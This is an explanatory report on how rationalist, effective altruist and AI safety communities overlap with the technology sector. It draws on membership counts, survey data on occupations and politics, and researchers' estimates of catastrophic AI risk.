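# The overlap between AI-risk communities and the technology sector, and what it shows about influence

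## Which communities, and which parts of the technology sector, are being compared?

Much of the early concern about advanced artificial intelligence arose in the rationalist community, effective altruism and the field of AI safety. Rationalists study how people reason and how they could reason better. Effective altruists use evidence to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. AI safety researchers and advocates try to keep AI systems from causing harm, and many worry most about catastrophes as large as human extinction. Many people belong to more than one of these groups, which this report calls "AI-risk communities".

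AI-risk communities developed in close contact with the technology sector. Many of their members trained or work in computing, and some work for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Observers disagree about whether the communities steer the AI industry or the industry steers them. Both conclusions depend on whom the observers count as members and which part of the technology sector they mean.

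### The rationalist community

The oldest strand began in 2000. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message on SL4, a mailing list about transhumanism and superintelligent AI, to February of that year, and the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to July. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In November 2006, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started a group blog, Overcoming Bias. In March 2009, Yudkowsky used his posts from it to start LessWrong, a forum that became the community's centre. Scott Alexander, an early contributor, later left to write his own blog, the predecessor of Astral Codex Ten. Meetups and conferences formed around these sites. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, also owns a conference campus in Berkeley and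 built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress.

No one keeps a list of members, so estimates of size start from web traffic. According to an answer in *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters*, a LessWrong thread, a typical week in 2024 brought about 40,000 visitors who did not log in, 4,000 who did, and 400 who wrote a comment. Traffic nearly doubled in 2025, according to Lightcone's figures, and about 4.2 million unique users visited the site that year. Most presumably read only a page or two. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) had 5,975 respondents, though reading a blog does not make someone a rationalist. Probably thousands of people take part regularly.

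### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) began at Oxford. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) traces it to Giving What We Can, a nonprofit created in 2009 whose members commit to donating a substantial part of their income, and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation created in 2011. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* reports that Toby Ord, Will MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson launched the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in February 2012, and that it became the umbrella organisation for both.

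AI risk is one of several causes in the effective altruism movement. Abi Olvera, who attended the movement's 2017 conference in California, complains that outsiders now overlook the others. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) lists malaria nets, vaccination, removing lead from paint and cash grants to poor households among these causes, and cites the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that its donors have saved about 340,000 lives.

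The most careful attempt to count effective altruists, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, is fairly old. It had 926 respondents who placed themselves in the top two of five levels of engagement, which cover people who attend an EA Global conference, help lead a group or work for an EA organisation. To estimate what share of such people had responded, the researchers compared the survey with groups of known size. For example, 613 respondents said they belonged to the EA Forum, which had 1,522 active accounts. Several such checks pointed to a response rate near 40%, which implies about 2,315 highly engaged people (926 divided by 0.4).

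People at the next level down, who follow EA material and "sometimes" apply it to their decisions, were harder to count because nobody knew their response rate. A rate of 30% would imply 2,443 of them and a total community of 4,758, while a rate of 10% would imply 7,330 and a total of about 9,600. Rethink Priorities estimated the total at 6,500, with a 90% interval of 4,700 to 10,000.

CEA's newer figures measure something different, namely how many people used its own programmes in a year. Li (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, reports four nested totals for 2025:

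- about 58,000 people who explored EA, for instance by viewing three pages of its website or clicking a link in its newsletter
- 10,000 who engaged repeatedly
- 4,900 who were starting to take substantial action on EA principles, a group that CEA measures mainly by attendance at EA Global
- roughly 2,700 in jobs that CEA classes as high-impact.

The largest total is more than twenty times the smallest. All four totals leave out the many people who give to the charities EA recommends without taking part in a CEA programme. Rethink Priorities noted that more than 24,000 people appeared to donate to GiveWell in 2017 alone.

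### The AI safety field

AI safety began as philosophy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Yudkowsky and to Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and describes effective altruism as a heavy influence. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the field's concerns into a technical agenda of five problems, including AI systems that exploit flaws in their reward signal and tasks too complex for people to supervise. Its first author was Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, so the field and the industry shared people from early on.

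The usual estimate of the field's size comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post that lists organisations and guesses how many full-time staff each has from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. It counts about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. One commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the true technical count was 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200. However, the non-technical list inflates the total by including staff few of whom would call themselves part of an AI-risk community. These include 50 people at the European AI Office and 15 at the AI Now Institute, a research group best known for criticising the power of technology companies.

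These numbers are rough. The post counts 105 safety and governance staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary in *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 at the same three companies plus xAI, whose team has two or three people. She counted some months later, but most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a safety job. The choice of count changes the estimated share of the field that works inside the industry, from about a tenth on the post's figures to more than a quarter if Olson's replace them.

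Researchers also dispute what the field covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that it should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, such as work on bias, privacy and misinformation. By that definition, the field is far larger, and most of the additional researchers have no connection with rationalism or EA.

### Who counts as a member

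Writers on this subject use at least six criteria of membership, often without saying which. The same person can count as a member under one criterion and not under another. Suppose an engineer named Nadia studies the inner workings of language models at a leading AI company. She reads LessWrong most weeks but has no account. She went to EA Global in 2025 but not in 2026. A foundation with roots in EA paid for her first year of research, and her husband works for Lightcone. She thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction. When asked, she says she works on AI safety and is not an effective altruist or a rationalist.

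| Criterion | Is Nadia a member? |
|---|---|
| Self-identification | No |
| Participation | Yes in 2025 by CEA's count; in 2026 only as an anonymous LessWrong reader |
| Employment by a community organisation | No, unless her company counts as one |
| Receipt of funding | Yes, in the past |
| Personal ties | Yes |
| Shared belief | Yes, if taking the risk seriously is enough; no, if the test is expecting the worst |

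Answers like Nadia's "no" seem to be getting more common. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Olvera also sees AI safety becoming a separate movement, with its own training programmes and many recruits who joined out of concern about AI and were never part of EA. Politics may add to this shift. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that senior figures in the Trump administration made effective altruism a target in September 2026, which gives people a reason to drop the label. If they do, a count based on self-identification would show the communities shrinking even though the same people were doing the same work.

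The rationalists' own survey may include people outside the community. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) announcement calls the survey the best view of who is in the community, but also urges readers who do not think of themselves as rationalists to fill it in.

Shared belief is the loosest of the six criteria. A person can start to fear advanced AI by reading a newspaper, or by building the systems, without having met a rationalist. The reliability of a claim about "members" depends on the criterion used to define them. The common mistake is to switch criteria partway through an argument, by counting everyone who shares the belief and then assuming they all have the loyalties of people who run community organisations.

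### Four groups inside "tech"

"Tech" is just as elastic. It can refer to any of these groups:

- People in computing occupations, such as programmers, data analysts and network administrators. They work in every industry, including banks, hospitals and universities.
- Employees of technology companies, meaning companies whose main business is software, computing or internet services. Many of them are recruiters, lawyers or salespeople who never write code.
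- Staff of the leading AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together employed more than 11,000 people at the time of Olson's column.
- The people who control those companies, through board seats, voting shares, or money and computing power that the companies cannot do without.

A programmer at a hospital is in the technology sector only by occupation, and a lawyer at a software firm only by employer. Nadia has a computing job at a leading AI company but controls nothing there. An investor with the right to appoint that company's directors may control a good part of it without being a programmer or working for any technology firm. Survey questions about occupation and industry can identify Nadia, the programmer and the lawyer, but almost never the investor, because investors like this are too few to show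 up in a sample.

### Control, influence and two opposed claims

Control is the ability to decide what an organisation does, even when others in it object. It can rest on votes, the power to appoint and dismiss, money, or some other resource the organisation needs to survive. Influence means changing what other people decide without being able to decide for them. If Nadia persuades her managers to delay a model for more testing, she has influenced the company. Directors who can replace the chief executive over the delay have control of the company. Some of the most important decisions in an industry may begin with an argument that somebody found convincing, but influence depends on the other side's consent and can fail when the two sides want different things.

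The line between funding an organization and controlling it is not always clear. In its fundraising appeal for 2026, Lightcone said it expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. If that sum depended on a single donor, that donor would come close to controlling Lightcone without holding any office there, whereas one of several hundred small donors would have very little say.

People who agree on little else claim that these communities steer the AI industry. In the hostile essay *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and puts Amodei among the earliest effective altruists. Rao (2026), who has blogged alongside the rationalists for almost twenty years, describes in *EA Safety* a scene that grew from one blog into institutions shaping the future of AI. The scholarly critique *Whose Safety?*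 (2026) argues that the field's way of assessing catastrophic harm shaped the safety frameworks that leading developers publish. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reports the Trump administration's complaint that effective altruism promotes AI "doom"; critics of the administration call this complaint a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

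Lightcone proudly makes a similar claim. In a request for donations, it wrote that ideas from LessWrong had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of five big AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI). This is an insider's judgement about influence. Of all these writers, only Torres comes close to alleging control.

Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues nearly the reverse, that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to oppose them and too willing to hand the future to AI. More generally, the claim is that the industry steers the communities. If that is right, there should be cases where the companies' money, jobs or goodwill changed what the communities said, funded or opposed. If the communities steer the industry, there should be cases where a company did something its other owners and investors would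 not have chosen, because community members made the decision or persuaded the company.

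## How many members of these communities work in technology?

Both claims rest on the same observation, that these communities are full of people from computing. This is accurate for the rationalists. In each of the last three LessWrong surveys with published results, more than half of the people who named their field named computing. The pattern is weaker among effective altruists. But nobody seems to have measured how many members of either community work for technology companies, because the surveys covered fields and skills but not employers.

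### What LessWrong users do

LessWrong users began surveying themselves in 2009. After several years with few or no responses, a volunteer who posts as Screwtape revived the survey in early 2023. LessWrong's *Surveys* index lists Screwtape's results for the surveys labelled 2022, 2023 and 2024. Another survey closed in January 2026, and Screwtape planned to publish an analysis later that month, but the index still listed no analysis in June. The first row of this table comes from Screwtape's *2022 Survey Results* (2023).

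| Survey | Opened | Responses | Practical computing | AI | Other academic computing | All computing | For-profit work in any field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | January 2023 | 186 | 36.0% | 18.0% | 5.1% | 59.1% | 39.3% |
| 2023 | December 2023 | 558 | 34.8% | 15.6% | 6.1% | 56.5% | 35.8% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 279 | 36.7% | 15.4% | 5.6% | 57.7% | 40.0% |

In 2023, about 526 people answered the question "In what field do you currently work or study?" Of these, 183 chose practical computing (programming, IT and similar work), 82 chose AI and 32 chose other academic computing. The next largest fields, engineering and mathematics, had 29 people each.

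With samples this small, the differences between years could easily be chance. The share in AI did not rise, which is mildly surprising because AI companies were hiring quickly in these two years after ChatGPT appeared. The categories may obscure a change. The label "Other academic computing" dates from when AI was mostly an academic subject, and Screwtape remarked in March 2025, when publishing the 2024 results, that AI work had probably become practical computing by then. Nadia, the engineer at a leading AI company in the previous section, could reasonably tick either AI or practical computing. So the 15% or so who chose AI are a mixture of company researchers, doctoral students, independent safety researchers and others, and the number who work for leading AI companies is unknown.

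The 56.5% for 2023 includes computer science undergraduates, unemployed programmers and people who do technical work elsewhere, such as maintaining a university's network, so it is not the share of rationalists employed by technology companies. Only 35.8% of respondents did for-profit work of any kind, while 26.1% were students, 8.8% were self-employed, 8.2% were unemployed and 6.6% worked for nonprofits.

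The published totals put only loose limits on the share of respondents who work at technology companies. The maximum is 35.8%, the share who do for-profit work, or a bit more if some of the self-employed count. The 56.5% in computing and the 35.8% in for-profit work add up to less than 100%, so in principle the two groups might not overlap, and everyone in computing might be a student, an academic or out of work, though that isn't believable. If people in computing were as likely as everyone else to do for-profit work, about 20% of respondents (56.5% of 35.8%) would have a computing job at a for-profit company. The true number is probably higher, because companies hire a lot of programmers. But this estimate includes programmers at banks and retailers, and it leaves out lawyers and recruiters at software firms.

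In an older and smaller survey, from July 2019, a user called johnswentworth asked LessWrong readers about their technical background so that authors could judge what their audience would understand. Taken together, the typical answers described a professional programmer who had majored in computer science, taken courses in economics and probability, and read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. That is close to the stereotype, but if the answers were independent of one another, only 2.4% of readers would match the description exactly, and about 12% would know at least that much. The answers are surely correlated, so the real shares are probably higher, but most readers may still not match the description.

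### Astral Codex Ten readers and overlapping membership

The largest survey in this area is the one Scott Alexander runs for readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The 2025 results post has no breakdown by profession, but Alexander offers a file with the answers of the 5,500 respondents, out of 5,975, who agreed to share them. That file is the best starting point for occupation figures on the blog's readers.

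In Scott Alexander's survey, 700 people (12.7%) identified as a "Less Wronger" or rationalist, 43.6% said "sorta" and 43.6% said no. In the LessWrong survey from about the same time, 120 people said they were members of the LessWrong community. Alexander's survey therefore reached almost six times as many self-described rationalists as LessWrong's own survey did.

Those 120 were also a minority of the people who took the LessWrong survey. They made up 45.5% of those who answered the membership question, while 42.4% said "sorta" and 12.1% said no. The profession figures in the table cover everyone who took the survey, and Screwtape's results do not break them down by membership. If people who said no are more or less likely to be programmers than people who said yes, the figures for members alone would be different.

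The same surveys are the best evidence on how far the communities overlap.

| Respondents | Community they were asked about | Yes | Sorta | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong survey, 2024 | Effective altruism | 26.0% | 30.6% | 43.4% |
| LessWrong survey, 2024 | Astral Codex Ten | 33.1% | 38.0% | 28.9% |
| LessWrong survey, 2024 | AI alignment | 23.8% | 28.8% | 47.3% |
| Astral Codex Ten survey, 2025 | Effective altruism | 11.9% | 33.5% | 54.7% |
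| Astral Codex Ten survey, 2025 | LessWrong or "rationalist" | 12.7% | 43.6% | 43.6% |

The measured overlap between LessWrong and effective altruism depends mainly on whether "sorta" answers count. Effective altruists make up 26% of LessWrong respondents without those answers and 57% with them. The question's wording also matters. In 2022, when people named the other communities they belonged to, 74 of the 186 respondents (40%) named effective altruism. A year later, Screwtape added the middle option, and 28% gave a plain yes. This difference does not show that effective altruism lost nearly a third of its rationalists in a year.

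The overlap between two communities can also be a large share of one and a small share of the other. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 47.8% of its respondents had also taken the 2022 Astral Codex Ten survey, but those 88 people were only about 1% of the blog survey's 7,341 respondents. Adding up the sizes of the communities to get a total for "AI-risk people" would count many people two or three times, and probably the most active ones most often.

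### Effective altruists, and the people who staff their organisations

Rethink Priorities asked about skills in the 2019 EA Survey, and 27.2% of the 1,206 people who answered had experience in software engineering. That is less than half the share of LessWrong respondents in computing, but the two figures measure different things. The EA figure can include people who have since left the field, such as a civil servant who once wrote software for two years. It also leaves out people in computing jobs who have never done software engineering, who may include some network administrators and machine learning theorists.

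The 27.2% figure is now seven years old, and Rethink Priorities does not appear to have published a comparable one since. Effective altruism has changed a good deal in that time, including by paying more attention to AI, so the figure is best treated as historical.

The 2019 answers also show that the staff of the movement's organisations differ from its other members in work experience. Among people who had worked at an EA organisation, the most common kind of experience was management, at 31%. Among people who were not looking for such a job, it was software engineering, at 35%. Organisations that make grants, run conferences or advise people on careers mostly need management and operations, while software engineers usually have well-paid alternatives and can support the movement by donating. The number of software engineers in the membership is therefore a poor guide to who runs effective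 altruism, because software engineering is especially common among the members least interested in working for it.

Some of the engineers who stay in industry are "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. In the 2024 EA Survey, 15% of respondents said they were doing this, up from 10.2% in 2022. But about 40% fewer people took the survey in 2024, so the number who reported earning to give probably fell slightly, from about 102 to 90 for every 1,000 people who responded in 2022. The number who reported doing other things fell much faster, perhaps because donors were more likely to keep taking the survey. The higher percentage is therefore weak evidence of a revival of earning to give, which the movement had played down for years. Nor does it measure technology employment, since people also earn to give in finance, law and medicine.

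### How large is the overrepresentation?

The overrepresentation ratio is a group's share of a community divided by its share of a comparison population. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 5.2 million jobs in computer and mathematical occupations in May 2023, or 3.4% of about 152 million jobs in all. In the same year, 34.8% of LessWrong respondents were in practical computing, which gives a ratio of about 10. Using all three computing categories (56.5%) gives about 17. The Bureau's category includes some AI researchers but leaves out students and most university teachers, so its best match lies somewhere between practical computing alone and all three categories.

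Both ratios compare groups that differ in many ways besides their interest in rationality. Half of the LessWrong respondents lived outside the United States. Their median age was 29, whereas the average American adult is about 50. Some 89% were recorded as male at birth, and about 70% had at least a bachelor's degree. Young male graduates are much more likely than other people to work in computing. If 10% of them do, a figure invented for illustration, the ratio compared with that group would be between 3.5 and 5.7. Ratios of 10 or 17 therefore reasonably describe how much the respondents differ from the US workforce, but they poorly measure how strongly working in computing predicts joining.

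A ratio would mean very little for the AI safety field, because more than half of the people in the count described in the previous section do technical research on AI systems, which is computing work by definition.

### Who fills in these surveys

All of these figures come from people who chose to answer. None come from a random sample, which would have required a list of members. Astral Codex Ten's *Take the 2025 ACX Survey* asked readers to spend 20 to 30 minutes on a questionnaire for a chance at one of five free subscriptions, and many people who like a blog will not do that.

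Where the size of the population is known, the response rate can be very low. Sarah, who works on the EA Forum for the Centre for Effective Altruism, published data from a user survey with 609 valid responses. About 13,700 people had logged in to the forum during the year to September 2023, so the response rate was about 4%. The LessWrong survey received 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020, 558 in 2023 and then 279. The size of the community did not change in the same way. Screwtape partly attributed the last fall to a busy December, which left less time to advertise the survey.

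People who answer the surveys tend to be the most involved. In 2024, 27% of respondents said that LessWrong's editors had promoted at least one of their posts to the front page. Screwtape did not believe this held for users in general and called it an obvious selection effect. About 41% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, which run to thousands of pages. Two thirds had written at least one comment or post, whereas only about 1% of the site's visitors commented in a typical week of 2024. In *2022 Survey Results*, 19 people regularly attended meetups and 11 regularly ran them. Screwtape suspected that these numbers reflected who took the survey more than they reflected meetups.

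The effect on the occupation figures is harder to judge. Programmers might be more likely to respond, because they spend the day at a computer and like data, or the busiest engineers might skip a survey that a student has time for. Without an assumption about the people who did not answer, the survey barely narrows the share who work in computing. If there were 5,000 rationalists in 2023, the share could be anywhere from 6%, if the 297 respondents in computing were the only ones, to 95%, if every non-respondent also worked in computing.

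Computing would still be heavily overrepresented among rationalists even if people in computing were twice as likely to answer the survey as everyone else. Their true share would then be 39% instead of 56.5%. For it to be as low as the 3.4% found in the US workforce, they would have had to be about 37 times as likely to answer, which is hard to imagine. But because smaller biases could still shift the results considerably, the exact percentages deserve little trust, and statements like "the share of programmers rose by two points" deserve none.

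### Why so many people from computing?

Most rationalists seem to find the community by reading something online. In 2023, 28.5% of respondents came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by Yudkowsky in which Harry is a young scientist. Another 16.3% followed a link from Scott Alexander's blog, and others came from other blogs, search engines or Overcoming Bias. About 70% arrived by one of these routes, while 11.1% heard about the site from a friend. A community that recruits this way will attract people who read a lot online, and many of them are probably programmers.

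There is much less evidence for the second half of that argument. Screwtape's results do not compare the professions of people who arrived by different routes. In 2024, respondents who had come from some other website could write in its name, and only two named Hacker News, a news site popular with programmers. If online recruitment brings in the programmers, they should be rarer among people who came through friends. Someone could check this using the individual answers, although friends of programmers are often programmers too, which could hide the difference.

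Shared mathematical interests are a better-supported explanation. If a taste for abstract and quantitative argument draws people to these communities, mathematicians and physicists should also be overrepresented, and they are. In 2023, 5.5% of respondents were in mathematics and 3.2% in physics, while mathematicians and physicists hold a tiny fraction of 1% of American jobs. Even allowing for students and for people who use their degrees elsewhere, these fields may well be more overrepresented than programming. Education alone does not explain this. Medicine employs far more people than mathematics and physics combined, and they spend longer in university than most programmers, yet only 10 respondents were in medicine, compared with 46 in mathematics and physics.

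If this explanation is right, the communities and the technology sector overlap partly because the same interests lead people to computing degrees and to websites about probability. This could happen without either group recruiting from the other. The argument is still indirect, because nobody has measured mathematical interest separately from occupation and tested whether it accounts for the pattern.

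Location cannot explain most of the survey figures, though people often mention it first because the rationalists' best-known institutions are in Berkeley, near the headquarters of several leading AI companies. Half of the respondents lived outside the United States, 60% had never been to a LessWrong meetup, and 73% said physical interaction with the community was not part of their everyday life. Location could matter far more for the small group who run organisations, share houses and change jobs in the Bay Area. That group may also matter more to the AI industry, but the published figures do not report its occupations separately.

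Career advice is a more plausible explanation for the number of technology workers among effective altruists than among rationalists. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, and the idea of earning to give both offer an altruistic reason to take a well-paid technical job. The 2019 figures fit this explanation, since software engineering was most common among people who were not seeking work in the movement's own organisations. But the figures would look the same if engineers had chosen their careers first, then joined effective altruism and found that earning to give suited their jobs.

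Such advice seems to play a minor part among rationalists. Only 4% of the 2023 respondents had found LessWrong through an effective altruist site. A year later, the median donation to charity among those who answered was $300, on a median income of $65,000, and 71% had given $2,500 or less. A few gave far more, which raised the average to about $7,000. People who had gone into computing to give the money away would have donated more.

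The remaining explanation is an interest in AI itself. Yudkowsky started LessWrong partly because he wanted people to think clearly about AI, and people who build software are well placed to find the topic interesting or alarming. This almost certainly explains some of the roughly 15% who work or study in AI, and it explains why the AI safety field consists largely of people with technical training. It is less convincing for the larger group in practical computing. Nearly half of the 2024 respondents said they did not belong to the AI alignment community even "sorta", and the most common route to LessWrong was still Yudkowsky's fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Among the 42 people who had joined within the previous year, that story and Scott Alexander's blog each brought in about a fifth.

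In all five explanations, people were in computing before they joined the community, but for many the order may have been the reverse. The median respondent in 2023 was 29 and had known about the community for five years, and a quarter of respondents were still students, so many must have discovered LessWrong before they had settled on a career. The community can also help people get jobs directly. In 2024, 34 of 268 people (12.7%) said that they had got a job or found an employee through it, 12 of them more than once. Screwtape's results do not record how many of these jobs were in computing. None of the published results include what people were studying or doing for a living when they first found LessWrong, and one extra survey question would settle much of this.

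## Do the communities share the technology sector's views?

People with the same training can still want different things. If the communities and the technology sector agreed about everything, the industry would behave the same way whichever group directed it, so the best way to look for influence is to examine the issues on which they disagree.

Members of the communities have political views similar to those of the sector's employees. In 2017 their views also resembled those of its founders, except perhaps on regulation, which most founders disliked. Safety researchers worry about AI much more than most people in the field do, though many employees of the leading AI companies now share some of their fears.

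### Politics and morals in the communities

The 2024 EA Survey had 2,078 respondents. About 70% leaned left, 11.9% were in the centre, 7.3% were libertarian and 4.5% leaned right. The movement had drifted towards the centre since 2022. Rethink Priorities could link many respondents' answers across the two surveys, and of the 228 linked respondents who had called themselves "left" in 2022, 61 had switched to "center left". People on the left were only slightly more likely than others to drop out of the survey, so most of the drift probably came from people changing their minds.

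In the 2023 LessWrong survey, 32.3% of those who chose a political label picked liberal, 25.2% libertarian and 22.3% social democrat. Only 2% picked conservative. Liberals, social democrats, socialists, greens, communists and syndicalists together made up about two thirds, close to the effective altruists' 70%. The two groups differed most clearly in their share of libertarians, which was more than three times as high on LessWrong. The answer options may explain a little of this difference, since LessWrong's list had no label for the centre and 17 people wrote in "centrist" elsewhere on the form.

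The communities' moral views are more unusual than their politics. Nearly two thirds of the LessWrong respondents leaned towards consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences, and 67% were atheists who did not consider themselves spiritual. Among effective altruists, 25.5% were vegan and 20.3% vegetarian. Nobody seems to have asked a good sample of technology workers the same questions, but it would be surprising if nearly half of them avoided meat.

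### What technology founders thought in 2017

The best survey of people who start technology companies is almost ten years old. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra drew a random sample of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They ran small pilot surveys on part of the sample and registered their predictions, then tried to reach 4,245 others in February 2017. Of these, 691 (16%) responded, and about 600 remained after the researchers removed those who were neither US citizens nor US residents. Most were millionaires. Founders whose companies had shut down were underrepresented, probably because their old email addresses no longer worked.

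For comparison, the researchers surveyed 1,152 people who had donated to political parties and 1,636 members of the public, including some millionaires. They asked everyone to choose between four combinations of policies:

| Government should... | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats in the public | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| regulate business tightly and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 53.8% | 31.8% |
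| redistribute but not regulate tightly | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| regulate tightly but not redistribute | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 9.1% |
| do neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 3.9% | 28.8% |

The founders were mostly Democrats, and 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. Most favoured higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year (83%) and universal health care even if it meant raising taxes (82%). But 82% also thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. Only 23.5% held the usual libertarian view that government should provide nothing except defence and police. One of the researchers calls this combination "liberal-tarianism" in Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023).

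Founders might oppose regulation only because it costs their companies money. To test this, Broockman and colleagues asked a random half of each sample whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's practice was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the public thought the florists' practice was unfair. This suggests that founders were applying a general belief about markets, since few of them can have had a financial interest in florists.

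A second experiment complicates this. The researchers asked people whether regulation of business does more harm than good, but for some of them replaced "business" with a particular industry. With the general wording, founders agreed about as much as ordinary Democrats did (2.61 and 2.58 on a four-point scale). When the question named banks, founders' agreement fell by half a point and ordinary Democrats' by a fifth of a point. So founders were quite willing to see some industries regulated. They differed much more from ordinary Democrats on unions, firing workers and Uber.

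People seem to hold this outlook before they have companies to protect. In the researchers' 2018 survey of Stanford undergraduates, 57% of computer science students chose redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39% of biology students. The students may have been thinking of their future careers, but the result fits the previous section's suggestion that computing and these communities attract people who already think alike.

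Founders and effective altruists had a fair amount in common. Both groups were mostly left of centre, and 44% of founders said trade policy should put the well-being of people abroad ahead of that of Americans, an unusual opinion that would not seem strange to effective altruists. Their views on regulation cannot be compared, because the communities' surveys did not include the questions put to founders. Founders answered questions about drones, self-driving cars and internet companies, in a year when few people outside the AI-risk communities were asking for laws on advanced AI.

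### The rightward moves of 2024 to 2026

Several of the sector's best-known leaders have since moved to the right. Elon Musk spent more than $75 million to elect Donald Trump and other Republicans in 2024, and the chief executives of Google and Meta attended Trump's inauguration. Fortune (2025) describes a stark divide between technology workers, many of whom are still liberal or progressive, and chief executives, venture capitalists and founders, who increasingly embrace conservative or libertarian ideas. In *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025), a former mayor of Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters, disputes that many people have changed and says the shift involves "a handful of people who've gotten the attention."

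Both accounts could be right, because nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 survey. The famous converts aren't a representative sample of founders, thousands of whom run companies that never make the news. An essay in the journal American Affairs argues that the story of a rightward shift ignores tension between technology leaders and Democrats that already existed in 2017. That seems plausible, because founders who always favoured redistribution and disliked regulation could switch parties without changing their opinions if regulation of their industry came to matter more to them than taxes. But this doesn't explain the founders who have taken up Trump's positions on immigration, which most founders in 2017 would have rejected.

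There is more evidence about employees, and most of it points the other way:

- In the 2022 midterms, 15% of political donations from employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta went to Republicans, according to Pardes and Burke, in *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*. This was a larger share than in either of the two previous elections, but still a small one.
- In 2024, employees of Google's parent company and their families gave Kamala Harris $2.16 million, nearly 40 times as much as they gave Trump, in figures that ThePrint published during the campaign.
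- Workers at Musk's own companies X, Tesla and SpaceX gave overwhelmingly to Democrats, as Semafor's *Elon Musk’s employees don’t share his politics* reported.
- Santa Clara County, which contains most of Silicon Valley, swung 8 points towards Trump in 2024 but still voted 68% to 28% for Harris.

These figures agree with one another, although donors are a small and unusually political minority and many people in Santa Clara County do not work in technology. A rationalist or effective altruist whose politics are typical of the community would fit in easily among Google's engineers, and perhaps less easily among its investors.

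### How likely do people think catastrophe is?

AI researchers commonly think that AI could cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 1,321 estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5%, and that a minority with much higher estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. Nadia, the engineer from the first section, thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction, which puts her close to the middle of her profession.

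The answers depend heavily on who is asked. For the same paper, people attending a public event at Harvard answered a similar question beforehand, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. Changes in wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than average.

Specialists disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together subject experts and people with strong forecasting records, estimates of the risk by 2100 ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. That range leaves out seven people who answered zero.

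The most direct comparison between safety researchers and people in industry comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. The table shows average agreement with four of the survey's statements, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

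| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, while safety researchers answered differently from both. If working for a company made people dismiss the risk, academics and people in industry should have differed more. People in industry were also the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

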